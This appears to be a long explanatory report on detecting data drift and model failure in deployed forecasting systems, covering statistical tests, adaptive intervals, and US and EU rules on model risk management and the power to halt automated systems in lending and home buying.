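The rule of thumb also does not account for the number of cases. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) builds on earlier work that turned the index into a statistical test. If nothing has changed and the old sample is very large, chance alone produces an average index of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new cases. With ten bins and 50 new cases, that is 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18, and about 35% of such batches exceed 0.2. A lender checking 14 unrelated inputs daily would get an alarm almost every day. With 5,000 new cases, the average is 0.0018, and even a value of 0.004 would be hard to explain by chance.

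*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms by drawing a batch of records each day for 30 days from census data that never changed. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm for PSI, at the usual threshold of 0.2, and for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions.

| Cases per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
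| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov results look too good. Singh set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, which should produce about 1.5 alarms per input over 30 days. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it. The PSI results are more convincing because they fit the theory, at least for the smallest batches.

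*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small bin can also trigger the alarm. A bin that grows from 0.5% to 8% of cases adds 0.21 to the index. Whether that matters depends on how well the model predicts for those cases. The alarm may also be caused by a fault in the data, such as a supplier that starts reporting incomes in thousands. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies how to assess a model when such faults and real changes in the population occur together.

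### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

A lender that assumes only the mix of applicants has changed can estimate the new default rate from old loans. It weights each old loan by its score band's new share of applicants divided by the band's old share. In the first example, loans to borrowers with low scores get a weight of 2, those with middle scores 0.8 and those with high scores two thirds. The weighted default rate is 11.6%, which matches the actual rate. In the recession example, the mix of applicants stays the same, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 8.6%, while 17.2% of borrowers default.

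Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and its confidence has been reliable, about 90 should be right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) refined this idea. If a model got 10% of old cases wrong, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of old cases fell below. The share of new cases below that level is the estimated error rate. On the image and text benchmarks of the time, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods' estimates. But in the recession example, the model receives the same inputs as before and assigns the same confidence, so this estimate would not change either. Solozobov notes that confidence-based estimates typically become too optimistic when the link between inputs and outcomes changes.

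Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of change. An analyst can determine a model's accuracy from new inputs only if the analyst's assumptions allow just one possible link between inputs and outcomes. One of their examples compares input drift with label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common but the people with each outcome look the same as before. The table applies this comparison to a lender whose model predicts default for everyone with a low score.

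| | Before | If input drift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with low scores | 26% | 38% | 38% |
| Low scorers who default | 31% | 31% | 63% |
| High scorers who default | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| All applicants who default | 10% | 13% | 30% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 28% | 20% |

The lender can see only that the share of low scores has risen from 26% to 38%. It should expect 13% of applicants to default under one assumption and 30% under the other. Since the lender sees the same data in both cases, no method can be right in both.

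Recent papers are more open about their methods' assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor that checks for disagreement between models and is designed to flag only harmful changes. Its low rate of false alarms is guaranteed only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Solozobov describes PRODEM, a method trained on Mastercard's data to estimate each month how much a card-fraud model had deteriorated. Such a method can be useful if new changes resemble old ones, but a lender in 2006 had no recent national fall in house prices to learn from.

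### Adding up the errors

When outcomes arrive, a firm can measure its errors directly. One large error may be chance, while a run of moderate errors in the same direction probably isn't. The cumulative sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

Here $z_t$ is the latest error divided by the standard deviation of errors in normal conditions, and the alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each period keeps the sum near zero while errors are ordinary. If every forecast is suddenly too high by 1.5 standard deviations, the sum grows by 1 each period and, starting from zero, sets off the alarm in the sixth.

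This sum cannot detect forecasts that become too low, so the firm needs a second one:

$$S'_t = \max(0,\ S'_{t-1} - z_t - 0.5)$$

Without a second sum to track errors in the other direction, the test raises fewer alarms than usual when errors shift that way. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives an example with a lower alarm level, where a single sum raises a false alarm every 200 periods on average. After a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the opposite direction, the average wait for an alarm grows to about 970 periods.

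*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two sums with a simpler rule that raises an alarm after any single error larger than three standard deviations. The figures are the average number of periods until an alarm.

| Lasting shift in the average error, in standard deviations | Single large error | Two cumulative sums |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
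| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Cumulative sums detect small lasting shifts much faster than the simple rule, which is slightly faster for very large ones. Factories often use both methods.

For one weekly forecast, 465 periods means a false alarm about every nine years. A retailer that applies the test to 1,000 products would have about two false alarms a week. It can raise the alarm level $h$, and an approximation that Bourazas attributes to David Siegmund shows what this costs. With two sums, the average time between false alarms is about

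$$e^{b} - b - 1, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

Raising $h$ from 5 to 8 increases the average time between false alarms in a single series from about 470 periods to about 9,600, so the retailer would have a false alarm about every ten weeks across all its series. But the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation also rises, from about 10 weeks to 16.

These figures apply when errors are unrelated from one period to the next. Bourazas shows that if half of each period's error carries over to the next, a test designed to raise a false alarm every 200 periods raises one every 38. Such carryover is common in forecasting. For example, if a firm predicts prices 13 weeks ahead every Monday, successive forecasts cover mostly the same weeks, so one surprise affects many of them. The usual remedy is to model how errors carry over and apply the test to the part of each error that the model doesn't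 predict.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for a given rate of false alarms, the cumulative sum detects a shift of the size it is designed for sooner than any other test. Cerqueira and colleagues nevertheless found its performance middling to poor. After sudden changes, its average rank among the 14 detectors in their benchmark ranged from 5.6 to 11.9, depending on the type of change. Two newer methods, SEED and STEPD, were the most consistent. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual. Moustakides's proof assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of errors before and after the change, whereas the sizes of the changes in the benchmark were unknown. The model in the benchmark also kept learning from each new outcome, so its errors may have shrunk before the sum could build up.

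Every outcome in that benchmark arrived immediately, so the ranking may not apply to a lender that waits years for outcomes. The researchers also shuffled the data to remove any earlier changes, which removed seasonal patterns and trends that would complicate detection in practice.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

A firm that cannot tell whether conditions have changed can at least adjust its stated uncertainty in response to its errors. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the width of a forecast interval. For a 90% interval, the analyst finds the size that 90% of past errors did not exceed and extends the interval by that amount on each side of the new forecast. This works if new errors resemble old ones.

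Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added a correction after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

The target miss rate $\alpha$ is 0.1 for a 90% interval, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The software uses $\alpha_t$ instead of $\alpha$ to set the width of the next interval. With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next interval slightly. Each outcome inside the interval raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so nine of them cancel one miss.

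The step size $\gamma$ involves the same tradeoff as the weight in exponential smoothing. With $\gamma$ at 0.005, it takes 23 misses in a row before $\alpha_t$ falls below zero and the interval becomes infinitely wide. With $\gamma$ at 0.05, it takes three, but chance misses then make the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily share-price volatility. Although they refitted their forecasting model every day on the latest 1,250 trading days (about five years), ordinary 90% intervals strayed far from 90% coverage for Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, while adaptive ones stayed close to it. They tested twelve shares and plotted the four on which the ordinary method had clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports a later simulation in which the average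 level of a series rose permanently and the forecasting model did not adapt. Ordinary 90% intervals covered about 84% of outcomes, and adaptive ones about 90%.

The method's guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but only over long periods. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the average miss rate after $T$ periods differs from 10% by at most

$$\frac{0.9 + \gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.005, this limit is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 periods but 36 points after 500, so a firm with weekly outcomes would have almost no guarantee for the first ten years. Actual results are usually much better than this worst case. Coverage that averages 90% could still be 92% in calm years and far lower in the months after a break, when the firm most needs the interval.

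The correction can also make intervals less accurate when conditions haven't changed. A perfect 90% interval will miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 periods, give or take 30. A rule that forces the count closer to 1,000 has to make some intervals too wide after bad luck and others too narrow after good luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method can keep the miss rate over $T$ periods within a multiple of $1/\sqrt{T}$ of its target on any data and still do about as well as ordinary intervals in stable conditions. Any requirement that tightens faster than that makes the intervals less accurate. They propose using ordinary intervals and intervening only when the running count is about to break its limit.

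None of these corrections can start before outcomes arrive. *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?* (2026) tested forecasts of university admissions in Vietnam before and after a change in the rules. Intervals set to cover 90% of outcomes covered 89.3% in 2024 but 74.6% in 2025. Each year's outcomes all arrive together, so an adaptive method could not have widened the 2025 intervals in time.

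### General-purpose models and live systems

Forecasters can now start from models pretrained on very large collections of data, such as the TimesFM-3 model in the first section. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models and found that their stated uncertainty matched outcomes better than that of two competitive alternatives, and that they were not systematically too confident or too cautious. Pretrained models can also be more accurate. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that when forecasting an American share fund a year ahead, the best of them had an error of 8.3%, compared with 9.7% for a standard statistical model. Their errors were almost equal one day ahead.

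Neither study measured how the models behave when conditions change. The tests on Californian traffic described earlier suggest that good average calibration can hide poor coverage during transitions. According to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the calibration of these models is still only partly understood, in part because results depend on how far ahead the forecast is and how researchers average them. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several newer methods for correcting intervals were developed for other kinds of forecaster and have not been evaluated on these models.

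A backtest can also overstate the accuracy of a pretrained model if its training data included the test period. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore recommends testing such a model on data from after its training ended. A model trained on records of 2020 may appear to forecast the pandemic well, but that is little evidence of how well it would forecast the next unexpected change. The cumulative sum avoids this problem because it uses only live forecasts and their outcomes. It also works when the firm cannot inspect the model's inner workings.

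There is much less evidence from live systems than from benchmarks. The detection studies above mostly took stored data and added changes whose dates the researchers knew, because nobody can be sure when conditions changed in a real business. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) asked people who run such systems what makes monitoring them hard. Their report for the American government's standards institute, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The barriers it lists include late, costly or missing outcome data, the difficulty of detecting drift, and a lack of agreed baselines and alarm levels. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how often their alarms are late or wrong.

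### Purchases made before the alarm

Consider a company that buys 500 homes a week at $300,000 each and learns each resale price 13 weeks later. Its average error normally varies by 2% from week to week. House prices then weaken, and it begins to overpay by 4%, or two standard deviations. Each week of outcomes adds 1.5 to the cumulative sum, so the alarm sounds in the fourth. By then the company has committed to

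$$(13 + 4) \times 500 = 8{,}500 \text{ homes}$$

It bought 6,500 of them before the first outcome arrived. A better test could save at most three weeks, or 1,500 homes.

To do much better, the company has to buy fewer homes while it waits or shorten the wait. It could cap purchases at 200 a week, or it could choose 16 homes at random each week and resell them within three weeks, without repairs. If results for individual homes have a standard deviation of 8%, the average of 16 has a standard deviation of 2%, and the usual weekly variation raises that to about 2.8%. Because this smaller sample is noisier, the same overpayment takes six weeks of outcomes to trigger the alarm instead of four.

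| | Weeks until the alarm | Homes bought by then |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 13 + 4 = 17 | 8,500 |
| Cap of 200 a week | 13 + 4 = 17 | 3,400 |
| Early resale of 16 a week | 3 + 6 = 9 | 4,500 |
| Both | 3 + 6 = 9 | 1,800 |

Each precaution costs money in normal times. If a home usually earns a profit of 1%, a permanent cap gives up about $47 million a year. When conditions change, the cap avoids 5,100 purchases that would lose $12,000 each, or $61 million in total, so it is worthwhile only if such changes come more often than about every 16 months. The cap costs far less if the company makes almost nothing on each home, as Zillow planned to. If a quick sale brings in 5% less, the early sample costs about $12 million a year and avoids losses of $48 million when conditions change, so it is worthwhile if a change comes at least once every four years.

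The company must choose the sample at random, because the results will look too good if staff pick the homes that are easiest to sell. It also has to allow for the usual discount for a quick sale, which may grow when buyers become scarce. Zillow would have learned more about its current offers from even an imperfect sample than from its guardrail, which used returns on homes it had bought months before.

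A company can also save the more expensive precautions for times of doubt. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes a method for gradual changes that estimates a model's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate, so the company knows when to pay for a few real outcomes. A company could also use an input alarm to decide when to take precautions. The alarm may justify buying more slowly for a few weeks, which the company can easily reverse if the alarm is false, but it is too weak a reason to close a business.

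A lender cannot make defaults happen sooner, as a company can with sales. It can watch for missed payments, but these are sometimes an unreliable signal, as they were during the payment holidays of 2020. The only option left may then be to limit how much it lends on untested assumptions.

### Vendor updates and automatic retraining

All these tests assume that the model stays the same while the world changes. Many firms now rent models from vendors who replace them, and a new version can shift a firm's errors overnight even if its market hasn't changed. An update can also hide a real change. If falling prices make forecasts 4% too high and a new version lowers every forecast by 4% in the same week, the recorded errors stay the same. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe named "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" as an obstacle to monitoring. Firms that build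 their own models face the same problem, as Upstart did when it launched Model 22 shortly before its economic index rose.

Good records make it possible to separate the effect of a model update from the effect of a change in conditions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for testing which brands language models recommend, stores the model's name, version date and access point with every answer so that researchers can estimate the effect of an update, although the published files for one part of the study lack this information. A firm can also keep a fixed set of cases and run them through each new version. Because the cases are the same, any lasting difference in the answers comes from the update. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the firm should run each case several times.

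Automatic retraining can hide a gradual change if the monitor always uses the latest training data as its reference. Suppose the share of low-score applicants rises by two percentage points a month, from 20% to 44% in a year. With two bins, comparing each month with the one before gives a PSI that never exceeds 0.003, so the monitor would miss the change. Comparing the last month with the original 20% gives a PSI of 0.27, which makes the change obvious.

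The cumulative sum has a similar weakness. A steady error of 1.5 standard deviations takes six weekly periods to trigger an alarm, so a firm that retrains every four weeks and resets the sum each time will never get an alarm, even if retraining does not fix the error. The firm could instead carry the sum over or restart it at 2.5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that starting at 2.5 cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 periods to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 periods to 430.

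Frequent retraining can make a model seem more current than it is. If outcomes take 13 weeks to arrive, a model that the firm retrained this morning reflects no outcomes from the last 13 weeks of purchases. Solozobov warns that if input alarms trigger the retraining, a harmless change may lead the firm to pay for retraining it did not need. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) compared detectors on this problem, using two datasets from wireless networks. The best of its new detectors triggered unnecessary retraining substantially less often than the standard ones.

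Large payment companies routinely run a candidate model alongside the live one before switching to it, according to Solozobov. A firm can also keep an old model running in the background and never retrain it, which helps identify the source of a change.

| Errors of the frozen model | Errors of the live model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Stay the same | Conditions have changed and retraining is keeping up |
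| Rise | Rise | Conditions have changed and retraining is not keeping up |
| Stay the same | Rise | An update or retraining has made the model worse |

A firm still can't make the comparison until the outcomes are known, and if it rents its model, it can do so only while the vendor keeps the old version available.

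## Rules for monitoring models and the power to stop them, 2011–2026

Detecting a change helps an organisation only if someone can then restrict or stop the model. In April 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks how to arrange this. In April 2026 they replaced their guidance with a shorter and looser version that leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself.

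### What supervisors asked for in 2011

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have people with no stake in the result validate each model by checking its design, data and assumptions, usually before the bank used it. Banks were then to monitor the model, compare its forecasts with outcomes, and review it at least once a year.

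The supervisors also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. They thought this depended on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. A critic whose bonus rises with lending has little incentive to object, and managers can ignore a critic who has no influence, however good the analysis.

The supervisors expected a model's users to be poor critics of it. Users rarely question a result that benefits them, and may assume a model is safe because business is going well. The supervisors therefore wanted validation to continue in good times, when loss estimates can become too optimistic.

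### The 2011 rules applied to models from before 2007

These rules covered banks, so they would not have applied to credit-rating agencies such as Moody's or to OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They would have applied to a bank that used the agencies' ratings in its own models, because banks had to check whether outside data suited their purpose. It is still useful to ask which faults the rules would have exposed in the agencies' and OFHEO's models.

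An independent validator at Moody's would have had to examine the guessed correlations in its CDO method. The 2011 guidance recommends changing an assumption to see how much the result changes. The table shows this test for Gary Witt's example CDO, with the same assumptions and Fitch limit as before.

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent number of independent bonds | Largest AAA slice |
|---|---|---|
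| 14% | 7 | 57% |
| 25% | 4 | 50% |
| 33% | 3 | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | None |

The calculation is crude with so few bonds, but a validator would still have seen that the size of the AAA slice depended heavily on a number nobody had been able to measure. The test cannot determine which row is right. In such cases the supervisors wanted banks to tell senior managers about the uncertainty and consider limiting the model's use.

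Ongoing monitoring would have led a reviewer at OFHEO to question its outdated stress-test equations, but the reviewer would have lacked the influence to change them because each change needed a public rule-making.

The supervisors also told banks to record every override of a model, the reason for it and how it turned out, and to treat a high rate of overrides as a sign that the model needed revision. The rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied overrode its model to enlarge the AAA slices of most of its CDOs. A reviewer could have noticed this in the agency's own files before any bond defaulted.

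For forecasts that take years to test, the guidance calls for both full backtests and early-warning measures that start soon after a model's launch. A mortgage lender could have counted borrowers who missed a payment in their first few months, which would have given it some evidence long before it knew the two-year default rate.

None of these checks would have revealed that house prices were about to fall. The supervisors did ask for tests outside ordinary expectations, but the investment bank that modelled a housing "meltdown" in 2005 had already run such a test and judged the outcome unlikely. Even when a rule requires a severe test, managers still decide how seriously to take the result.

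### Fifteen years of compliance

Banks invested heavily in regular validation, documentation and new organisational structures to follow the guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). That investment does not show whether forecasts improved or losses fell.

The OCC issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in May 2000, before most of the subprime boom. Neither prevented the crisis, which gives some reason to doubt that the 2011 version would be effective, although it went further by covering how banks develop, use and govern models as well as how they validate them.

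Researchers might be able to test whether SR 11-7 improved forecasting, because bank supervisors adopted it at different times. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, did not adopt the guidance until June 2017. If the guidance helped, forecast errors should have fallen sooner at banks under the other two supervisors than at FDIC-supervised banks of similar size and business. Researchers would need the banks' internal forecasts to check this.

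### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three supervisors issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2). It keeps validation, monitoring, comparison with outcomes and effective challenge, but covers each in much less detail.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion |
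| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Analysis of overrides | Expected | No specific advice |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

The $1 billion figure comes from Orrick. The 2026 guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does unusual business. It still covers machine-learning models that predict defaults, but not AI agents that negotiate loan terms.

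The new text also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law that result from poor model management. An examiner who finds that a bank has never backtested a lending model must therefore show that this makes its lending unsafe or unlawful before criticizing the bank.

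The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the revision. The OCC (2026) added that it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden. According to Orrick, banks and the OCC had indicated that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The supervisors excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they considered it "novel and rapidly evolving".

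The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends that choice, arguing that no fixed framework could keep up. It argues that banks' existing duties to manage risk still apply, and that the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models. A lender that sticks to a cruder method, for example, may turn away good borrowers.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), another opinion article, accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but criticizes supervisors for removing the rules without replacing them. When several AI agents work on one process, each may use another's output, so one agent's mistake can spread to the others. The article asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent it runs.

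*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the 2011 guidance, which largely assumed that a validated model would stay stable between reviews. An AI system that retrains every week goes through 52 versions a year. The guidance required banks to validate material changes, but a bank could argue that no single week's retraining was material. This gap supports the supervisors' view that the old rules needed changing, and it also strengthens the case for writing new ones.

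Orrick's comparison shows that the supervisors dropped the detailed advice on overrides, early-warning measures and testing a revised model alongside the original. For ordinary forecasting models, these omissions may matter more than the exclusion of AI. The checks address faults in the rating agency's CDOs, in the mortgage equations and possibly in Upstart's launch of Model 22. Banks can still carry them out, but a manager who wants to save money can now argue more easily for stopping them.

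Supervisors have kept asking about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they were raising it in routine bank examinations by June 2026. In September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants federal supervisors to go further and scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. The demand did not single out SR 26-2.

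### The record an overlay needs

SR 26-2 lists overlays as a possible remedy when a model stops performing as expected, along with adjusting or redeveloping the model. An overlay is quick, so it can be the best choice in an emergency. It can also let a bank keep using a broken model, or make a sales target look like a forecast, as former employees allege happened at Zillow.

In this example, a lender's model predicts that 8% of borrowers will default. Staff think this is too low and add an overlay of 3 percentage points. The next year the lender installs a better model, but nobody removes the overlay.

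| | Model's prediction | Overlay | Forecast used | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8% | +3 points | 11% | 10% |
| Second year | 10% | +3 points | 13% | 10% |

In the first year, the overlay cuts the error from 2 points to 1. In the second, the new model's prediction is exactly right, but the overlay makes it 3 points too high. If the lender had saved only the adjusted forecasts, it would see the error grow from 1 point to 3 when the new model arrived, and might blame the model instead of the overlay.

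The lender therefore has to store the model's original output and the overlay separately. It should also record who approved the overlay, why, and what evidence would justify removing it. An expiry date matters most when outcomes take years to appear, because nobody can show in the meantime that the overlay was right. Any change to the model should prompt a new review.

Under SR 26-2, banks should document and justify the changes they make when they customise a vendor's model, but the guidance does not specify what record to keep for overlays in general. The stricter 2011 guidance called for adjustments to be independently reviewed and to err on the side of caution. Under the principle of caution, the rating agency's overlays would have needed an especially good justification, because they made CDOs look safer.

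Caution can be hard to define. A company buying homes is cautious when it offers less, but a grocer that orders less during a panic may leave customers without food. In 2011, supervisors also warned that banks could use conservative adjustments as an excuse not to improve a model, and that users may start to discount forecasts they consider too gloomy.

### Monitoring newer AI systems

Banks have had decades to work out how to check a default model, but people who monitor newer AI systems told Rao and colleagues that they lack trusted standards and are often unsure what to measure. The researchers held three workshops in April and May 2025, then sorted comments from participants and passages from published papers into six categories of monitoring. The questions in the table apply these categories to a lender.

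| Category | A question for a lender |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Do borrowers default as often as the system predicts? |
| Operational | Does every application get a decision on time? |
| Human factors | Do loan officers notice when the system is wrong? |
| Security | Can applicants manipulate the system to get a loan? |
| Compliance | Do its decisions obey lending law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it shut some groups out of credit? |

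Drift and missing outcomes belong to the first category. A loan eventually produces an outcome, but an AI-written summary of an applicant's finances may never have one, because there is no agreed correct summary to compare it with. Someone has to check samples by hand, which is expensive, and workshop participants also reported difficulty finding qualified staff.

One participant asked how monitoring for drift works when an organisation responds quickly to what it finds. Suppose an alarm suggests that defaults will rise from 8% to 12%, so a lender refuses its riskiest applicants, and 8% of the remaining borrowers default. The lender cannot tell from the default rate alone whether the alarm was right and the response worked, or the alarm was false.

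Another participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others described commercial pressure to move fast and a lack of incentives to report incidents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the study, and its summary, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor among the open questions. The participants were interested enough to attend a workshop, so organisations that pay less attention to monitoring may be less prepared.

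### European duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes most software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers, which develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must collect and analyse data on the systems' performance for as long as they are in use. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must monitor them according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

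These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that assess creditworthiness. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

The Act protects the people a system affects more than the company that relies on it. Discrimination against applicants could lead to a lending model's suspension, but losses to the lender alone might not. Software that forecasts router sales or sets offers for houses is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months. A lender that deleted its logs after six months could not check a two-year default forecast, though financial rules may require it to keep them longer.

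### Who can halt the system

Under the 2011 guidance, bank staff who control risk should have the authority to restrict a model's use. SR 26-2 does not repeat this, but it calls for those who challenge a model to have enough standing to get it changed.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examiners that deals with AI more directly. Following an executive order, the framework calls the technology "super intelligence", but it uses the term for AI in general, not just systems that outperform people. The OCC (2026) advises judging a system's risk by the consequences of failure and how much the system can do without a person. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

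According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may specify in advance when a person must review or suspend a system. For systems with serious consequences, the bank may also test how it would suspend them and continue operating. The framework sets no requirements, so an examiner can ask about these arrangements but cannot cite the framework to require them.

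The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. The choice depends partly on speed. If a system approves 600 loans an hour and a person needs five minutes to review one, reviewing them all would take 50 people. One person on the loop who can stop the system within ten minutes would limit further lending to 100 loans, or $1 million if the average loan is $10,000. If that person first has to spend a day finding an executive, the system would lend another $144 million.

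The following arrangements would put these principles into practice. The triggers are examples, and each organisation would have to set its own levels.

| System | Who may halt it | Trigger | What runs instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices homes | A risk officer whose pay does not depend on purchases | A random sample of quick resales falls well short of forecast | Appraisers price a small number of homes |
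| Makes loans | Risk-control staff | Early missed payments far exceed predictions | A simpler model, with lower limits on lending |
| Orders stock | A supply manager who answers for unsold stock | Stock exceeds ten weeks of sales | Staff approve large orders, and software replaces only what has sold |

The power to restart the system should not belong to the manager whose targets are harder to meet while it is off. Software can also cut back automatically, as Upstart's did in 2025. This saves time, but it relies on the same model whose accuracy may be in doubt.

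The right fallback depends on what caused the problem. If a vendor's update introduced an error, the organisation can return to the previous version, but if conditions have changed, that version may be just as wrong, and the organisation has to commit less money until it knows more. Michigan's hospital could do without its sepsis alerts, but a company cannot quickly bring back appraisers or buyers it has dismissed, so it needs to keep some employed and in practice. The 2011 guidance likewise called for banks to plan for losing access to a vendor's model.

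Halting a system also does not cancel purchases already under contract, so an organisation has to allow for them when it sets the trigger. If a company can afford to hold 1,000 homes and usually has 300 signed contracts waiting to close, it must stop making offers when it owns 700.
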